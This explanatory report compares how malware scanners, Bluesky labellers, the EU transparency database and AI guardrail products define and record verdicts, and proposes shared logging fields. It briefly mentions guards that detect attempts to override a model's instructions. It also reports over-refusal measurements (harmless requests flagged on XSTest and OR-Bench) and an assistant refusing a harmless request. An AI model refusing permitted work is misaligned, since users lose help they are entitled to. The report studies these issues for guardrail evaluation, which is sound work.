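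Researchers often ignored this instability. Of 115 earlier papers that Zhu and colleagues surveyed, 104 relied on a single scan, and 50 used an any-flag rule, treating a file as malicious if even one of about 70 engines flagged it. Requiring several engines to agree made the results more stable. In a test with ordinary harmless programs, any threshold from 2 to 15 engines worked well. A good threshold was much harder to find when the harmless programs were obfuscated. Legitimate developers sometimes disguise their code this way to protect it. These tests used only 356 files, and all the malicious ones were ransomware, so the best range could differ for other malware.

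A higher threshold helps less if engines copy one another. *AVClass2* cites Mohaisen and Alrawi, who found clusters of engines with copied labels. Zhu and colleagues also found groups of engines whose verdicts were so strongly correlated that they advise against counting the engines as independent. Similar verdicts don't prove copying, because two products may use the same detection technology. Either way, ten matching alarms could represent far fewer than ten separate judgements. To correct for this, AVClass2 discards labels that seem to come from the same manufacturer or detection method.

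Some researchers relied on a few reputable engines instead, but they disagreed on which to trust. One team chose five engines, only two of which were on another team's list. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, these hand-picked engines weren't always more accurate.

Guardrail makers could copy VirusTotal's list of possible results more directly than any other part of it. Google Threat Intelligence's *File Analyses* has separate values for files that an engine considers harmless, files on which it has no opinion, file types it can't analyse, timeouts and failures. XACML makes similar distinctions for access control. Each VirusTotal result also includes the engine's version and the date of its last update.

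Even here, "undetected" has two definitions. *File Analyses* defines it as meaning that the engine "has no opinion about the file". VirusTotal's guide to its reports defines it as a result in which the engine "does not detect the file as malicious". A reader of the guide could easily think that 60 "undetected" results mean 60 engines judged the file safe, when under the first definition those engines gave no opinion.

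### Bluesky's independent labellers

Bluesky lets anyone run a labelling service. *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024) explains that a labeller attaches short text labels to posts and other items, and users choose which labellers to follow and how to react to each label. Labellers can define each label publicly and suggest how to display posts that carry it. Because the label records a finding and the user's settings decide the action, one person can hide everything with a certain label while another sees it as normal.

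Bluesky opened the system to outside labellers on 15 March 2024, and 62 accounts had announced themselves as labellers by 1 May. Bluesky's own moderation service is by far the best documented labeller. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) collected its public output for 2025, which included 10.7 million post labels with 13 values.

This design lets labellers define the same label differently. For example, one labeller might use "misleading" for false medical claims and another for edited photographs. A user who follows both will see the same word for different problems, but can check who applied it and read that labeller's definition. Bluesky's system therefore makes differences in meaning easier to discover but doesn't remove them. It depends on users reading the definitions, which many probably don't.

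The official service doesn't define all of its labels either. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) left out "!hide" and "!warn" because the service doesn't describe them. Both names refer to actions, so a user can tell what an app should do with the post but not what is wrong with it.

The researchers also wanted to know whether people or software had applied the labels "rude", "intolerant" and "threat". They concluded from the long, inconsistent delays that people had. That inference is reasonable, but a field stating this explicitly would have been better evidence, provided labellers used it more consistently than platforms use the EU's automation field.

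Separating labels from reactions would suit guardrails well. A company could buy verdicts from several guards and decide for itself which findings should block a message. But a Bluesky label can arrive hours after a post and still be useful, while a guardrail usually has to reach its verdict before the user sees the reply. Bluesky also lets users ignore most warnings, which wouldn't be acceptable for a guard that stops an agent from deleting files.

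### Comparing labels on the same item

To find out whether two organisations mean the same thing by a term, researchers need to see how both label the same item. This is much easier in some of the three systems than in others.

| System | What participants share | Can outsiders compare labels on the same item? |
|---|---|---|
| DSA Transparency Database | Fields and lists of options | Rarely, because statements don't identify the content |
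| VirusTotal | Result values and the file itself | Yes, because many engines scan the same file |
| Bluesky | A label format and public posts | Yes, if both labellers have reviewed the post |

The EU's database has an optional field for a product's barcode number. If shops filled it in, researchers could check whether two of them gave the same reason for removing the same toy. They can't do this for posts, so they may never know whether two platforms that report different amounts of "violence" have different users or different definitions.

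On Bluesky, a missing label could mean that a labeller had approved the post or had never looked at it. Researchers could count how often two labellers applied the same label to a post, but they couldn't assume that a labeller had judged every unlabelled post harmless.

Malware researchers have the further advantage that an expert can often settle a dispute about a name by examining the file, because two programs belong to the same family if they share enough code. Reading a disputed post doesn't always settle whether it is rude or threatening, as Majumdar and colleagues found on Bluesky.

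## What shared vocabularies have been proposed for AI guardrails?

No proposal so far gives guardrail makers a complete shared vocabulary for verdicts. MLCommons, an industry consortium, has published common definitions of harm. Contributors to OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets standard formats for recording what software does, have drafted shared terms for describing what a guardrail did. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail converts the output of many guards into one format. Another approach lets each operator give the guard model a written policy instead of relying on common rules, so the rules behind a verdict are at least known.

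These proposals mostly deal with different parts of a verdict, so a company could adopt several of them at once.

### Harm categories: AILuminate

AILuminate is MLCommons' safety benchmark for chatbots. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which includes a written standard defining 12 hazards. One of its aims is to give companies, researchers and regulators a common language.

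| Group | Hazards | Can an operator leave them out? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons | No |
| Nonphysical | Nonviolent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate, privacy | No |
| Contextual | Sexual content, specialized advice | Yes, if they pose no hazard in that product |

Unlike many other lists, the standard describes acceptable as well as unacceptable replies in each definition. A reply may describe a violent crime but may not "enable, encourage, or endorse" one. Demeaning people for their profession or political affiliation doesn't count as hate. The standard also has general rules for difficult cases. Under these rules, a character in a story can encourage a bank robbery, although the chatbot can't.

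The rule on specialized advice covers financial, medical, legal and electoral matters. A reply passes if it includes a disclaimer, and reviewers must ignore whether the advice is correct. Llama Guard 3 has a separate category for false voting information, so the two systems can give opposite verdicts on a reply that includes a disclaimer but gives the wrong closing time for a polling station.

| Reply about closing time | AILuminate's rule on advice | Llama Guard 3's elections category |
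|---|---|---|
| Correct, with no disclaimer | Violating | Safe |
| Wrong, with a disclaimer | Nonviolating | Unsafe |

Checking for a disclaimer is quick and doesn't require reviewers to know every town's election rules, but it can't catch a confident falsehood that ends with "please verify this information".

Guardrail developers have partly adopted MLCommons' hazard categories. Meta aligned Llama Guard with them, and 12 of Llama Guard 3's 14 categories correspond to AILuminate's hazards. Llama Guard 3 came out before the 2025 *AILUMINATE* paper, which may explain why some category boundaries differ. The *CourtGuard* reviewers also worked from MLCommons' policy. But helping to write a standard doesn't commit a company to using it. *AILUMINATE*'s first author works at NVIDIA, whose guard models use a different list.

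The standard also has several gaps that matter for guardrails:

- **Requests and actions.** It covers single text replies from general-purpose chatbots. A guard that screens users' requests or an agent's tool calls can borrow the category names, but has to write its own rules.
- **Attacks on the model.** None of the 12 hazards covers attempts to override a model's instructions, which many guards exist to detect.
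- **Defamation of the recently dead.** False and damaging claims are unacceptable if they concern a living person and acceptable if the person died at least 25 years ago. The definition doesn't settle the case of someone who died ten years ago.
- **Choosing a category.** Human reviewers only have to decide whether a reply breaks any of the rules, not which one. High agreement between them would therefore not show that they understand "privacy" or "hate" in the same way.

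An official evaluator could settle some of these cases. AILuminate has one, a group of language models that classifies each reply as violating the standard or not, but MLCommons keeps the models and their training data secret. If they were public, a developer could use them as a guard and get a perfect score without having a perfectly safe product. That's a good reason for secrecy in a benchmark, but it also means that two guard makers who disagree about a reply can't use the evaluator to settle the disagreement. Anti-virus companies had a similar problem because they had no reference collection to settle which name was right.

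### Decisions: the OpenTelemetry drafts

OpenTelemetry records each operation, such as a call to a model or a tool, as a "span" with named fields. If every guardrail used the same fields, an operator could count blocked actions across products without writing a translation for each one.

Contributors have drafted at least two shared vocabularies for AI guardrails. One has five decisions (allow, deny, modify, warn and audit) and separate fields for the finding, the policy version and the target, which is what the guardrail checked. Another, *Agent threat detection semantic conventions*, has four decisions.

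| What the guardrail did | First draft | Agent threat detection draft |
|---|---|---|
| Let the content or action through | allow | allow |
| Stopped it | deny | block |
| Changed it, for example by masking a name | modify | No value |
| Let it through with a warning | warn | warn |
| Waited for a person to approve it | No value | ask |
| Only logged a finding | audit | allow, plus the rule and its severity |

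Most of the words are easy to map, but "modify" and "ask" have no counterpart in the other draft. The second draft omits values such as "redacted" because a longer list might lead vendors to use it in different ways. Omitting them could cause the same problem, since one vendor might record "allow" and another "block" when a guard masks a credit card number and sends the rest of the message on. Agent Policy Specification's *PolicyDecision*, a separate proposal, has a "redact" value for this case.

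The second draft's best idea is that the reported action must be the one actually taken. According to the draft, a guardrail in test mode misleads operators if it reports "block" without blocking anything, so it should record "allow" and put what it found in other fields. Under this rule, if Google's Model Armor returns a block and the calling software ignores it, the action would have to be logged as "allow".

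The draft also requires any finding to include the name and version number of the rule set it came from. That would have helped with Llama Guard's renumbering, since a log could show which version an "S10" came from. But a guardrail that finds nothing can record "allow" without identifying its rules, so a reader can't tell which harms it checked for.

The draft's severity levels are another weak point. They run from low to critical, but each vendor decides what "high" means, and the draft acknowledges that severities may be inconsistent. Azure's scale stops at "high", so its most serious cases could be rated one level below another vendor's. One of the draft's motivating examples, a count of high-severity blocks across all products in a week, would therefore mean very little despite looking precise.

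### The reviewers' objections

Reviewers of the second draft objected to field names beginning with `gen_ai`, according to the contributor eeee2345 in *OTEP*, the draft's public discussion. The draft switched to names beginning with `agent` because some guardrails inspect an agent's tool calls before any language model is involved. Another reviewer asked for product names to be removed so that the draft wouldn't appear to favor any vendor's rules.

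The contributors also hadn't settled whether "warn" and "ask", which fall between "allow" and "block", should be one value, though the draft includes an argument for keeping them separate. That seems right, because a warning lets an action go ahead, while a request for approval stops it until somebody answers. With only a warning, an agent could delete a customer's files before anyone reads the message.

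eeee2345 closed the draft on 16 May 2026, the day it was submitted, after an OpenTelemetry maintainer explained that the project doesn't generally use that kind of document for naming conventions and suggested continuing elsewhere. eeee2345's closing comment used a different version of the vocabulary, describing the fields with the old `gen_ai` prefix and listing "matched_pattern", which the draft doesn't contain.

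The wider project is also unfinished. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* page now sends readers to a separate repository for generative AI. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, writes that the move took place in June, and that on 21 August the new repository still labelled its conventions "Development" and had no official release. Wang uses the project's own repository as a source but writes for TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway that uses these conventions. Anyone who adopts the field names now should record which version they used.

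The conventions already include an event for evaluation results, with fields for a score, a label and an explanation. A guard could use it to report "unsafe", but the word would still be ambiguous unless the operator also recorded the policy.

### Microsoft's version

Microsoft has built guardrail records into its own OpenTelemetry library without waiting for a finished standard. The library records each decision separately from its findings, so one decision can have several findings.

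| Record | Required | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The decision, and the type of content or action checked | Policy name and version, the guardrail's name and version, a reason, whether the content was changed, a hash of the input |
| Each finding | Risk category and severity | Policy name and version, a score, a decision for that finding |

The first row comes from Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailDetails* and the second from its *Interface GuardrailFinding*. Together they have fields for nearly everything a reader needs to interpret a verdict, except the threshold. But the policy version is optional, so a valid record can show that a guardrail denied a request for high-severity hate speech without identifying the definition of hate speech it used.

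Microsoft describes the score as a "risk/confidence score" from 0 to 1, so one vendor could use it for severity and another for confidence. Severity also has its own required field, but OpenAI's moderation endpoint and WildGuard don't return a severity, so a developer who logs their findings has to make one up.

Another problem is that the library's example code records the decision as "allow" before the guardrail runs, then changes it to "deny" after a finding. If the guardrail crashed before finishing and the developer hadn't handled that case, the record could still read "allow" for content that was never fully checked. XACML's separate result for errors avoids this problem, and starting with a value such as "pending" would too.

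The most useful optional field may be the hash, a short fingerprint of the input. If two guardrails record the same kind of hash for the same text, an operator can match their verdicts item by item without storing the text. Most published studies of guardrails don't allow this comparison.

Findings go into the log under the name `microsoft.security.finding`, so other companies' software would have to be written to recognize Microsoft's name in order to read them. NVIDIA has made a similar compromise in NeMo Guardrails, which follows OpenTelemetry's conventions for model calls but records a block in its own `rail.stop` field. Operators can therefore compare the speed and cost of model calls across products more easily than the guardrails' actions.

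### Software adapters: any-guardrail

Mozilla.ai's *any-guardrail* is a Python library that lets developers switch between guards without rewriting their application. *Introducing any-guardrail* presents it mainly as a way for researchers and developers to try out different models. Every guard returns the same set of fields, and the main one, `valid`, is true if the content passed.

According to Mozilla.ai's *Types*, the output also has fields for a score, categories, a recommended action, an explanation and the guard's original response, but none for the policy or its version. Most fields can be empty, so `valid` is the only verdict an application can count on getting from every guard.

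The single `valid` field has to cover very different judgements. Mozilla.ai's *Taxonomy* lists nine things a guard might look for, including harmful content, personal data, irrelevant answers and claims that a source document doesn't support. A `valid` value of false could mean that a reply explained how to make a bomb or that it was off topic.

The library partly makes up for this by publishing what each guard was designed to detect and whether it screens inputs or outputs. Software could use that list to avoid treating a personal-data scanner's pass as evidence about violence, which is the purpose of a "not applicable" result. But the list's categories are broad. Violence, sexual material and self-harm all fall under "content safety", so the list doesn't show which guards cover self-harm.

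### What happens to WildGuard and Lakera

WildGuard outputs three yes-or-no answers. According to Mozilla.ai's WildGuard page, the adapter sets `valid` to false if either the request or the reply is harmful, so six of the eight possible combinations of answers become false. The adapter also returns false if it can't read WildGuard's output.

| What WildGuard found | What it means | `valid` |
|---|---|---|
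| Harmful request, refusal, harmless reply | The assistant turned down a bad request | False |
| Harmful request, no refusal, harmful reply | The assistant helped with a bad request | False |
| Harmless request, refusal, harmless reply | The assistant refused for no good reason | True |
| No readable answer | The check failed | False |

The adapter cautiously treats a check that hits an error as not passed, and it marks the error in a separate field. But an application that reads only `valid` can't tell the error from a real finding. If a software update left the adapter unable to read WildGuard's answers, a chart of checks not passed would appear to show a wave of attacks.

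The list of categories still includes the three original answers, but the library's example code could misrepresent them. The code puts the name of every category marked "triggered" into a list called `flagged`. WildGuard's categories include "response_refusal", so when an assistant refuses a harmless question, the refusal appears in `flagged` even though `valid` is true. A company that used this list to count harms would count refusals as harms.

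Lakera's commercial screening service reports its confidence in five levels, from "confident" to "unlikely". *Lakera Guard Guardrail Usage* describes an adapter that converts these levels to scores, from 1.0 for the highest to 0.2 for the lowest. The score is 0.0 if nothing is detected.

These numbers put the levels in the right order, but they aren't probabilities, so a score of 0.2 doesn't mean that one in five such messages is an attack. A developer who set a threshold of 0.5 for OpenAI's scores and then switched to Lakera would be applying it to a five-step scale whose numbers Mozilla.ai chose. The score also reflects only the most confident detector, so a message containing a phone number could score the same as a jailbreak.

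Lakera's customers choose which categories to flag, and how strictly, in an online dashboard. Changing those settings can change `valid` for the same messages, even if the application's code, the adapter and the model stay the same. The common output has no policy field, so the application's records wouldn't show why the result changed.

Developers who need these details can still find them, because the library keeps each guard's full response. But they have to write code for each guard, which the library was meant to spare them. A single pass-or-fail answer is reasonable for a quick trial of several models, but it leaves out too much detail for an audit of why a system stopped somebody's message.

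### Comparing benchmark scores

Mozilla.ai takes more care with benchmark results than with live verdicts. *Benchmarks & Model Cards* explains that the library treats two scores as comparable only if they share the same dataset revision, label mapping, metric, threshold policy and testing software. This rule would prevent some mistakes that made earlier comparisons hard to interpret, such as ranking guards tested on different versions of the same dataset.

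The rule depends on people filling in the details. The published results for both WildGuard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard list the revision of every dataset as "unspecified". Software would treat two unspecified revisions as identical even if they were different. But the same version of the testing software produced both sets of results here, so they are probably comparable.

| Test | What it measures | WildGuard | gpt-oss-safeguard |
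|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | Harmless requests flagged | 1.2% | 10.0% |
| OR-Bench | Harmless requests flagged | 78.9% | 43.9% |
| Aegis | F1 score | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | F1 score | 0.82 | 0.83 |

WildGuard raised far fewer false alarms than gpt-oss-safeguard on one of two sets of harmless requests and far more on the other. A shared score format makes this reversal easy to see, but it can't show which set is more like a company's own traffic.

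The list of conditions also doesn't include the written policy. gpt-oss-safeguard judges content against whatever policy the operator gives it. Unless the testing software always supplied the same policy, two tests of the model could use different policies and still meet every listed condition and count as comparable.

### One verdict in two formats

Suppose a user asks a company's assistant to write a message that will frighten an ex-partner into moving out, and the assistant refuses. WildGuard checks the exchange afterwards and labels the request as harmful and the reply as both a refusal and harmless. The company uses WildGuard only for monitoring, so nothing happens to the user or the message.

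The table shows how this verdict would come through in any-guardrail's format and in Microsoft's.

| Part of the verdict | any-guardrail | Microsoft's format |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard judged a request and a reply | Only implied by the category names | Survives, though each record has one target, so it may take two |
| The request was harmful | Survives as a triggered category | Survives as a finding, with a severity that the developer has to invent |
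| The assistant refused | Survives as a triggered category | No field of its own; it could go in the written reason |
| The reply was harmless | Survives as an untriggered category | Lost unless the developer records a second decision for the reply |
| The policy was WildGuard's own | Lost | Survives if the developer fills in an optional field |
| Nobody stopped anything | Lost; `valid` is false | Survives as "allow" |

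The any-guardrail format preserves WildGuard's findings better, while Microsoft's format better records what the company did about them. The code in any-guardrail's introductory example prints "Blocked" whenever `valid` is false, so a developer who copied it would log a block that never happened.

Converting one format into the other would add errors, even where the conversion seemed reasonable. A program that received only `valid: false` would have to choose between "allow" and "deny", and most programmers would probably choose "deny". A program that received only Microsoft's "allow" would probably set `valid` to true, and the record would no longer show the harmful request.

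### Machine-readable risk vocabularies

The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) is a set of concepts and relationships that software can read. Delaram Golpayegani, Harshvardhan Pandit and Dave Lewis published it in 2022, basing it on the draft EU AI Act and international risk management standards. It links an AI system to its purpose, its risks, the sources and consequences of those risks, and the controls that reduce them. VAIR, a companion vocabulary, supplies specific terms to use with those concepts.

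Both vocabularies describe risks rather than verdicts. A bank could use AIRO to record that its chatbot might give harmful financial advice and that a guardrail is one of the controls for that risk. The record would be true no matter how many messages the guardrail flagged. AIRO wasn't designed to represent the score a message received or the threshold that applied.

Such a vocabulary could still help show which risks each guard checks for. If guard makers listed those risks using terms with fixed identifiers, software could detect, for example, when a "safe" verdict doesn't cover fraud. The makers would still need to agree on what each risk includes, which is the problem AILuminate's definitions are meant to solve.

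### Supplying the policy instead

Operators can write their own categories instead of using a shared set. gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy and reasons about whether content violates it. In the adapter that Mozilla.ai describes in *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the developer provides the policy once, and it accompanies every message. The answer is either "VIOLATION" or "SAFE", and the only category is "policy_violation".

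This has advantages over a guard with built-in categories. An operator who saves the policy knows which rules the model was given, and can send the same text to a second model and compare the verdicts. A children's game and a sexual health clinic can use the same model with opposite rules on sexual content. When the law changes, the operator can edit a paragraph instead of waiting for a new version of the guard.

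However, "VIOLATION" means only that the content broke some rule in a policy document, so a log of these verdicts can't be interpreted without that document. any-guardrail's common output doesn't include the policy, and the adapter adds a short instruction to the end of the policy. To reproduce a verdict, an operator would need to keep the policy, the added instruction and the model version.

One policy can also contain many rules. If an operator puts threats, fraud and spam in a single document, the result has no separate field showing which rule the message broke. The model's written reasoning may mention the rule, but software can't rely on that. Running the model once for each rule would show which one was broken, but it would multiply the compute needed. Asking the model to name the rule would take less compute, but the rule it names may not be the real reason for the verdict.

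Supplying a policy removes much of the doubt about which rules applied, but the model may still misapply them, as Llama Guard's mistakes under Bluesky's rules showed. Cisco's results suggest that newer models apply detailed policies more consistently.

### Common rules or local ones?

The case for common rules is strongest when people need to compare products. A hospital choosing between two guards can't learn much from their rates of "unsafe" verdicts if each maker defines the word differently. Regulators tracking trends across an industry have the same problem. Common rules would also help small companies, which may not have anyone who can write a good policy. Artificial Analysis observed in 2026 that there was no common standard even for evaluating guardrail models.

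Common rules can also hide differences in interpretation. AILuminate applies the same policy in every country, but several of its definitions depend on what is unlawful. For example, its nonviolent crimes include unlawfully making or using regulated substances. Growing cannabis at home is legal in most of Canada and a serious crime in Singapore. Because the definition doesn't specify which jurisdiction's law applies, two reviewers could both apply it faithfully to instructions for home growing and disagree.

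Context also matters within a single country. *GuardSet-X* (2025), a benchmark built from safety guidelines in eight fields, is based on the observation that the same risk category can have different implications in different fields. For example, asking what dose of a painkiller becomes dangerous is routine for a pharmacist using a hospital's system, but could be a warning sign on a chat service for teenagers. A guard that returned the same verdict in both settings would be wrong in one of them.

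Some differences come from values, and better wording won't remove them. AILuminate's definition of hate allows content that demeans people for their political affiliation. One operator might see allowing such content as essential for political debate, while another might want to protect its users from it. If a shared vocabulary forced both to use one definition, their figures would match, but they would still disagree about what to allow. They would then tend to interpret the definition differently, as platforms that report to the EU's database already do with the options they share.

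AILuminate handles part of this by setting a minimum standard. Its developers expect some companies to be stricter, and they let operators switch off the two contextual hazards. A minimum works well for child sexual exploitation, where few legitimate operators would want a looser rule, but less well for specialized advice, because an operator who switches that category off for a medical assistant also removes the rules on legal and electoral advice.

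Operators can use different policies for different purposes. A company could use its own policy to decide what to block, then rerun the same guard on a random sample of messages under a common policy such as AILuminate's, extended to cover requests. The second set of verdicts would be used only for comparison and wouldn't affect users. Majumdar and colleagues tested Llama Guard under two policies in much the same way.

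Standardising the format of guardrail records makes more sense than standardising the rules. A Canadian company and a Singaporean one can follow different laws and hold different moral views on cannabis and still both log what they checked, which policy and version they used, what they found, the threshold and what they did. The OpenTelemetry drafts and Microsoft's library already contain most of these fields. Making the policy version compulsory, even when the guard finds nothing, would be a small change with a large benefit.
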